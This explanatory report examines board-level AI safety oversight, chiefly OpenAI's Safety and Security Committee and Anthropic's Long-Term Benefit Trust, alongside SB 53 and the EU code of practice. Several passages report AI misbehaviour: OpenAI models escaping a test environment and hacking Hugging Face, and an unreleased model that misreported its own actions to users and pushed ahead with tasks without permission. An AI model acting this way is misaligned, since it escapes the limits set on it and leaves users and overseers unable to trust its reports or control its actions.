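# Board-level safety oversight at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

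## What is a board-level safety body, and how can one be judged?

A board-level safety body is a group, on a company's board of directors or beside it, whose job includes overseeing the safety of the AI models the company builds. As of December 2026, four leading AI companies have something that fits this description, some more loosely than others. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, elects most of the directors. Google DeepMind relies mainly on councils of its own executives. Microsoft relies mainly on a board committee with a broad remit and on offices within its management.

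The people who run an AI company have strong reasons to release models quickly, because releases bring in revenue and rivals are close behind. A safety body is meant to have people with less to gain also review the evidence, and perhaps to give them the power to block a release. Whether any of the four bodies has that power depends on some details of company law.

### How a company is governed

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive hires the other managers, who run the company from day to day. Most boards meet only a few times a year, so they delegate parts of their work, such as accounts or executive pay, to committees of directors. A committee's charter sets out what it covers and whether it can decide on the board's behalf or only make recommendations, so two committees with similar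 names can have very different powers.

When Anthropic explained why it set up its Trust, it listed what ties company directors to shareholders. Shareholders elect and remove directors, only shareholders can sue them, and companies often pay directors partly in shares. A member of the public whom an AI model might harm has none of these ways to influence directors.

One partial remedy is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI Group, which the OpenAI Foundation controls. Microsoft and Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, are ordinary corporations. The PBC form gives directors legal room to delay a profitable model for the public's sake, but it doesn't let anyone outside the company force them to. Anthropic concedes that the form does not make directors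 directly accountable to anyone except stockholders.

The other document that matters is the safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model shows them. A framework might set a threshold at the point where a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or could break into well-defended computer systems on its own, and list the safeguards the company must have in place before going further. Because frameworks mostly cover what should happen, a safety body matters to the question of who reads the test results, who judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and who can rewrite the framework if it becomes inconvenient.

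### Deciding, appointing and advising

A safety body can have direct power to stop a model's release. Stopping one is much easier when the release requires the body's approval, because the model stays unreleased if the body does nothing. If the release goes ahead unless the body objects, its members have to learn of a problem in time and agree to act.

The power to appoint and remove decision-makers is slower and blunter than the power to overrule them. A body that elects directors usually cannot overrule them on a particular launch, but it can replace them afterwards, and directors who know this may behave differently beforehand. This effect is real but very hard to observe from outside, because it works through what directors expect.

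A chief executive can ignore an advisory council, even one that is expert, well informed and influential. Companies tend to call all of these arrangements "oversight", so it helps to ask each time which one they mean.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known use of a board's power at an AI company was at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit board with six members then controlled the company, and investors had no vote on it. On November 17, four of the six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. They gave little further explanation.

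The board's decision to dismiss Altman was formally final. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a job leading a new research group, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of those four directors left the board.

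One episode does not prove that formal power over an AI company is worthless.

An outside law firm reviewed the events, and OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. So nobody knows how staff would have reacted if the directors had been able to point to a failed safety test. Still, when a company's main assets are its researchers and its access to an investor's computers, a board that loses both seems to have little left to govern.

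In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees went further, arguing in an open letter that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid effective oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" are not sufficient to change this. A California State Assembly analysis of an AI bill that was later vetoed opens by quoting the letter.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its central section, listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* as updated on January 1, 2026, requires them to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for carrying out its own rules, and how the company reviews risk assessments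 and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally.

This is a duty to describe, and SB 53 does not require a board committee or specify who must make the decision. The full act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions directors in only one place. Large developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

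*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, the state lets them design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. New York and Illinois have taken up similar frameworks. A company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so a company that writes a safety committee's approval into its framework turns a private promise into a legal duty. But the penalty is small, at most $1 million per violation (0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers), and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

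The European Union goes further in regulating how companies organize themselves internally. Its AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice offers one way to meet them. On September 9, 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

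Measure 8.1 of the code, in the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, divides responsibility for severe risks into separate jobs. Executives who run research or products manage the risks. Another executive, who must not run research or products, monitors how they do it. Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance that the system works. A board committee or "suitable independent bodies (such as councils or boards)" oversee the whole system. A company that adopts this division, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met the measure.

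This requirement is fairly loose. The code's glossary defines an "independent external" party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but it does not define an "independent body", so it is open to argument whether a council of a company's own executives qualifies. Measure 8.1 also makes the overseers responsible only for "processes and measures", which a committee could oversee without ever voting on a particular model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarizes Measure 4.2 as requiring companies to base go/no-go decisions about development, release and use on whether the risks are acceptable, but Measure 8.1 does not reserve those decisions for the overseeing body.

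### Why internal use matters

By late 2026, AI models appear to pose dangers even before companies release them, though much of the public discussion assumes that danger begins at release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who describe a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use only or to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

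Anthropic's own risk reporting supports part of this account more firmly. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said in August that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, autonomous tasks and data generation. It had no plans to release the model, which it called one of many exploratory versions it trains in the ordinary course of research.

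A model in that position can do harm even if it has no customers. During testing in 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is consistent with the act's definitions, under which most reportable incidents involve death, injury, or harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

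SB 53 and the EU code both cover internal use, but more weakly than release. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and exempts those summaries from public records requests. The EU code counts a company's own use of a model as "use", but its deadline for a full risk assessment is before the model goes on the market, and a model kept inside the company may never reach that point. A safety body whose authority starts at release likewise has no authority over a model that is only used internally.

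### Five tests

The following questions apply to a committee, a trust or a council alike.

1. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them? A chief executive who picks the overseers, or can drop them after a disagreement, is to a large extent overseeing themselves.
2. What can the body block? It may be able to stop a release, delay it, attach conditions or merely object. The answer should also cover internal use, and whether managers can change the safety framework without the body's consent.
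3. What financial and employment ties do the members have? Shares are the obvious one, but a salary matters at least as much. An executive who reports to the chief executive is badly placed to overrule them.
4. What do the members get to see? They might receive full test results or a short summary from the managers who want the release. It helps if they can question staff in private and hire outside experts. Measure 8.2 of the EU code lists access to information among the resources that overseers need, along with people, money and computing power.
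5. What is the body known to have done? Evidence could be a delayed launch, a published objection or a resignation.

Poor access to information can undermine a body's power to block decisions, because members cannot stop a danger they never hear about. The record of past action is the hardest criterion to interpret. If a body has never blocked anything, it may be ineffective, or managers may have dropped their riskier plans before asking, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. Independent audits might eventually help. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes California's newly enacted system of state-recognized AI verification organizations.

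### A case to work through

Suppose a company has finished training a model, and tests put it above a danger threshold in the company's own safety framework. The model can find and exploit flaws in well-protected computer systems without human help. The safety team doubts that the planned safeguards will hold, but customers are waiting and managers want to release the model on schedule.

OpenAI came close to this situation in 2026. In August it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On September 1 it said that Astra had reached its "critical" cybersecurity threshold but would soon be released broadly anyway, with the strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A decision about a release may therefore be as much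 about its conditions as about whether to allow it.

In the hypothetical case, somebody has to tell the safety body about the test results, and the body has to have a say before the launch date. If its members object, the chief executive may have to stop, or may be allowed to carry on and explain later. Meanwhile, the company's engineers may already be using the model to write code and help build its successor, and the body may or may not have the authority to stop them.

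## Can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stop a model?

The committee has formal authority to stop a release. OpenAI agreed to this with two state attorneys general in October 2025, and the committee's chair has since testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice. It is much less clear whether the committee can stop OpenAI from using a model internally, or whether it hears about problems early enough to act on them.

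### From advice to oversight

OpenAI's board formed the committee on May 28, 2024, six months after the failed dismissal of Sam Altman, the chief executive. At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. *OpenAI board forms safety and security committee* (OpenAI, 2024) lists four directors as members: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees were also members, including the heads of security and alignment science. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

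Zico Kolter followed in August. He heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and his research team had found automated ways to bypass language models' safeguards. OpenAI (2024) also listed his roles at the engineering company Bosch and at Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup.

The review led OpenAI to make the committee an independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. OpenAI announced the change on September 16 in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, read Altman's departure from the committee as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. The announcement also gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. This wording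 left it unclear whether the committee could act alone.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into OpenAI Group, which the OpenAI Foundation controls. The committee stayed with the Foundation. The committee's newest member, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined on September 9, 2026.

### How independent are the members?

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that the committee had four members in November 2025. If none of them has left, it has five as of December 2026. Kolter and Christiano are directors of the Foundation only and attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as non-voting observers. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are directors of both. The committee's voting rules are not public, but if it decides by simple majority, those three could outvote the other two.

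Nine of the full Foundation board's 11 members, including Altman, also sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website's review of the first year after the restructuring. Kolter and Christiano are the two who do not. The Foundation's board set out the committee's powers in a written resolution in September 2024, so it can presumably change them.

Some members have business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), a report by staff of two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he holds shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

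Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem, and once served as a trustee of Anthropic's Trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He expects that AI may soon automate AI research, and he worries that current training methods reward agents for gaining power and covering their tracks. In his view, neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he called his decision neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

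Christiano also kept his government job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates advanced AI models. An official in that position could go easy on OpenAI, or could bring what he knows about a rival's model into an OpenAI meeting. The OpenAI Foundation said in a footnote to its announcement that, as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This broad recusal deals with the most obvious problem, but he would still know about earlier evaluations. The footnote also doesn't mention any recusal at OpenAI if the committee has to discuss a dispute with his agency.

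### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

Delaware's attorney general represents the public as the beneficiary of Delaware nonprofits, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. OpenAI therefore wanted both to agree not to oppose its restructuring, and each asked for commitments in return.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27, confirms that the committee can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is less detailed but lists the same power in nearly the same words.

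The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could matter more than the power to halt, since a model that needs approval stays unreleased until the committee approves it. But the memorandum defines the right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and outsiders don't know what that practice was. Not For Private Gain reported that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution, or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security". The committee's approval might therefore be necessary for every major launch or for only a few.

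On safety and security issues, a separate rule requires the committee's members and OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. O'Brien summarized this, fairly accurately, as a promise to put safety ahead of financial considerations. The rule is stricter than the ordinary one for PBCs, but directors could still disagree, because one could sincerely believe that an early release serves humanity, for example by helping defenders find security flaws before attackers do.

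Kolter has the right to attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He must also receive the information directors regularly get, plus anything more they get about safety. But this right to information depends on what managers tell the board. If they leave out an awkward test result, it gives Kolter no claim to that result. OpenAI's 2024 announcement promised the committee briefings from company leaders on major releases and regular contact with the safety teams, but that was a company policy.

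California can enforce the memorandum in a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't terminate it without the state's consent. But OpenAI only has to give the attorney general advance notice of changes to the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has also asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee will keep its contractual rights after OpenAI's stock market listing, which is reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner.

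### The Safety Advisory Group and internal use

The committee's members are part-time and do not test models themselves. OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, gives much of the technical judgment to a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group. This group determines which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The committee can overrule a favorable finding by demanding more safeguards, but it probably relies heavily on the staff group, since a finding that a model is below the threshold gives the directors little reason to look more closely.

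In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than the Preparedness Framework. It does not give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibilities, and it largely covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, whereas the Preparedness Framework also applies to internal use. SB 53's penalties apply to the newer framework. If this reading is right, OpenAI could bypass the Safety Advisory Group on an internal model without breaking the California law.

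The memorandum is also ambiguous about internal use. Its oversight clause covers "model development and deployment", and the approval right refers back to that clause, but the halting clause mentions only "release". If the committee wanted to stop OpenAI's engineers from using a model, it could argue that internal use is part of development and that cutting off access is a mitigation measure. OpenAI could reply that the text allows the committee to halt only a release. No such dispute has become public.

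OpenAI has restricted internal work but has not publicly credited the committee with doing so. After the Hugging Face hack, it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of that run to August 28, after the company had put new security requirements in place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. Neither OpenAI post mentions the committee.

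### Has it ever stopped anything?

In November 2025 Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could request delays until OpenAI had met certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, saying its proceedings were confidential.

He testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had delayed models many other times by asking for more data before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

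This testimony is the best evidence that the committee does real work, but it is limited. It doesn't include when the committee made the two requests or what worried it. Because managers granted both requests, the testimony is also little evidence of what would happen if they refused one. Managers may fully accept the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays they didn't much mind.

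OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra at the "critical" cyber level, on September 3, 2026, looks like a harder test. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework, unchanged since April 2025, listed no safeguards for models at that level, because OpenAI had planned to update it before any model reached it. OpenAI put together safeguards for Astra as it went. In 2024 the company had said that the committee would approve its safety framework, so one would expect the committee to have examined these safeguards closely. OpenAI's posts about the launch do not make clear whether it did.

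A few weeks later OpenAI abandoned a release altogether. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, published in The Wall Street Journal on September 28, Zeff (2026) reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more often dishonest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. In a statement quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Jain said the company wanted development to be safe both internally and when it ships a model to users.

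Researchers found the problem, and an executive explained the decision to cancel the launch, but it is not public who made that decision. No source appears to credit the committee. It may have been involved privately, or managers may have cancelled the launch before the committee had to decide anything. An early cancellation by managers would be good for safety but wouldn't be evidence of the committee's power.

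### What reaches the committee

After the Hugging Face hack, an OpenAI spokesperson promised a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The committee does not appear to have published anything about the incident. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures, or whether it had any part in the decisions that led up to the hack.

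Boards rarely publish their deliberations, so this silence doesn't prove that the committee was inactive. But Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and by that standard outsiders have very little to judge the committee on.

Staffing is a related problem. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, the report he co-wrote for Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group "ensures safety". That description is odd, because the Foundation's committee is supposed to oversee safety at OpenAI Group.

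The committee therefore relies on safety staff inside the company, and OpenAI reorganized them in the summer of 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson denied this, saying the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reporting to Jain. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that responsibility now lies with senior people in separate teams. They disagree partly about what counts as a team, but it matters more to the committee whether anyone below Jain still sees all the risks together.

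In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny in the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they leaked information about a new model design to the press, and say they believe they acted within their jobs when they dealt with outside safety organizations. Wang also explains that she opened an executive's sensitive email by accident, through access she had earlier asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes. This is only the former employees' account. Their broader complaint is that the dismissals have made remaining staff afraid to speak up. Staff who do so are one of the few ways a part-time committee can learn what managers leave out.

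The three also recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, avoid developments that make it harder to monitor how its models reason, and set clear rules for working with outsiders. The committee does not appear to have answered publicly. OpenAI acted on the first recommendation on November 16, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside organizations would work on-site. One was METR, an evaluation group that the three had feared OpenAI would drop. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but several told NPR that the program fell far short of it (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Even so, if the assessors' findings reach the committee, they could give it evidence unfiltered by managers.

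### The hypothetical case at OpenAI

If the model with dangerous hacking abilities belonged to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would judge whether it had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. Company leaders would then brief the committee, because this would be a major release. If the committee shared the safety team's doubts, it could withhold approval or insist on stronger safeguards, and managers could not legitimately object on the grounds that customers were waiting. The most likely outcome is a delay followed by a release with conditions, much like the one OpenAI chose for Astra.

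If Altman released a model that the committee had tried to stop, the Foundation's board could remove OpenAI Group's directors, and California could go to court. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the Group's board, so they would be voting on whether to remove themselves and their colleagues. Both remedies would probably take longer than launching the model. Employees and investors might also side with Altman, as they did in November 2023.

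The committee is in a much weaker position if nobody tells it about safety concerns. The Safety Advisory Group might accept the safeguards while a few engineers still doubted them, and after the October dismissals those engineers might hesitate to contact a director. The committee would then have the power to stop the release but no particular reason to do so. Meanwhile, other engineers would probably already be using the model to build its successor, and the committee could stop them only if OpenAI accepted that the committee's authority covers more than releases.

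## How much power does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have?

The Trust can elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors, but it normally has no vote on whether to release a model. Anthropic's safety framework makes one potentially important exception. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its founders and employees together appear able to overrule the Trust, even though the Trust is meant to keep a check on the company.

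### How the Trust works

The Trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Trustees elect their own successors in consultation with the company (Anthropic, 2026). Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

The trustees control Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets them elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his managers decide which models to build and release, under the board's supervision. Trustees who disliked a planned launch would have to persuade the directors to step in, or replace them with people who would.

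Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the Trust needs additional approval to fill one of the four board seats. Without that approval, the Trust could be sure of only three of the seven seats.

Anthropic must also notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. This notice gives the trustees time to object but no power to veto. They also advise the board and senior managers.

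Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation permits its directors to weigh the public's interests, and the company designed the Trust to give them a reason to do so. The Trust chose most of the directors, so they have reason to listen to it. Anthropic expected the board to make the big decisions and the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust's designers presented it as a modest experiment.

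### Who sits on the board?

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed the directors and who had elected them as of October 7, 2026:

- The Trust elected Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was vacant.
- Holders of common shares elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.
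- Investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, of the investment firm Spark Capital.

The Trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. Narasimhan's appointment on April 14, 2026 appears to have brought its total to four, ahead of a 2027 deadline. But Kreps left the board that May, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. For more than four months, it had the right to elect a majority but had elected only three of the six sitting directors. Under the company charter at the time, as loops points out, the chief executive broke any tie. If the board had split evenly over Amodei's plan for a dangerous model, he would have had the deciding vote.

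Anthropic's October filing with US regulators also disclosed a safety and risk committee of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, names Narasimhan and Liddell as its members. The Trust appointed both to the board and neither works for Anthropic, so the committee looks reasonably independent of management. But neither is an AI researcher and both have other careers, so they will depend heavily on what staff tell them. According to Sharma, the committee "helps oversee" model safety and security. Nothing public suggests that managers need its approval for a release, so it looks weaker than OpenAI's committee.

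### The one decision that needs the Trust's approval

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, leaves most decisions to managers. Sharma explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to develop or deploy a model.

The exception applies when Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that its models would add little to the risks that other companies' models already create. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, the document that contains the assessment. Under Anthropic's own policy, the company cannot proceed if the Trust withholds approval, so the Trust can block it without persuading the board or dismissing anyone.

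Requiring extra approval makes sense here because companies in a race can each point to the others and all end up releasing models that none would have released alone. But the managers write the Risk Report, and if they conclude that their safeguards are good enough, they don't need the argument about rivals or the Trust's approval. Sharma asks who ensures that Anthropic gets the required approvals before it goes ahead, and how the company would settle a disagreement between managers, the board and the Trust.

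*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. That is true of certain Risk Reports but too broad as a general description.

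The policy can also change. Earlier versions required board approval for any change, after consultation with the Trust, so the trustees could comment on a proposal to weaken the policy but not block it.

### What changed with the share offering

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion. Trading began on November 19, and offerings normally close within days of the first trade, so the new rules presumably now apply.

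Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of them is for sale.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |
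| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of three directors |
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The Trust elects four directors but has no say in general shareholder votes, where the founders hold 50.1 percent through a single Class F share. The founders can't use that share to elect the Trust's directors, but they now control elections for all three remaining seats, including the kind of seat that investors used to fill. Popular AI reports that Anthropic can sell more Class A shares without reducing the founders' percentage. If most of the continuing founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

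Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, on its nominating committee. She helps oversee how the company finds directors, although she cannot choose the Trust's directors.

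Once most of the founders have left and their share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but expects the founders to be largely in charge for the foreseeable future.

### Who can overrule the Trust?

Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the Trust described "failsafe" provisions that allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power.

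The voting thresholds for shareholders to override the Trust have caused some confusion. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists the threshold until November 2025 as 75 percent of voting power, excluding some classes of shares, with an alternative route involving majorities of the founders' and preferred shares. The reported threshold after that is 85 percent. In October 2026, loops read the charter and found that it no longer gave shareholders any way to override the Trust, and that converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

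All of these figures describe Anthropic before the offering. Mowshowitz reports that under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This would explain why employees now have special shares that give them no money and few votes. The old 85 percent figure is a poor guide to this arrangement because outside shareholders have at most 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they could not reach 85 percent without the founders. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* that several parties would have to agree to less drastic changes.

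*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that predates all of this, is the best-known criticism of the override. It argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the important details. On this reading, trustees who know that stockholders can abolish their powers will avoid serious confrontations, so the override constrains them even if no one uses it.

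Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, sees merit in letting investors end the Trust. There is a reasonable case for this, since the trustees answer to no voters and pick their own successors. If they became reckless or incompetent, someone outside the Trust would need a way to correct the mistake. Anthropic made a similar argument. It wanted a structure that people could not easily evade when the stakes were high, but doubted that anyone would get such an unusual design right on the first attempt.

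The offering answers part of the criticism but strengthens another part. Outside investors who care only about profit can no longer abolish the Trust by themselves, and the trust agreement is now public. Anthropic filed it alongside the proposed charter, among the 33 exhibits that Rijo (2026) examined in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. But Fried's case for an override held by investors does not fully apply to one held by insiders. Insiders may care more about safety than the average investor does, but they aren't independent, because the founders include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check, and many employees own shares whose value depends on successful launches.

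The trust agreement also specifies who can sue to enforce it. According to Sharma, outside shareholders need at least 10 percent of the relevant votes, held continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, that stake could cost up to $150 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' company have separate rights to enforce the agreement. California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court over its memorandum, but Sharma mentions no public official with a similar right to enforce the trust agreement.

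### How independent are the trustees?

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trust had four members and one empty seat on October 21, 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs it, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and Stubbs had just been appointed.

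The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so they have less to gain from a launch than almost anyone else involved. Anthropic (2026) described them as independent of management and investors when it announced Bernanke's appointment, but the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role could help preserve the mission or raise questions about independence, and called the design "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character.

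Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But a ban on owning shares does little to keep trustees independent if they can go straight into senior jobs at the company, because a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it. A waiting period of a year or two would reduce this risk with fairly few drawbacks.

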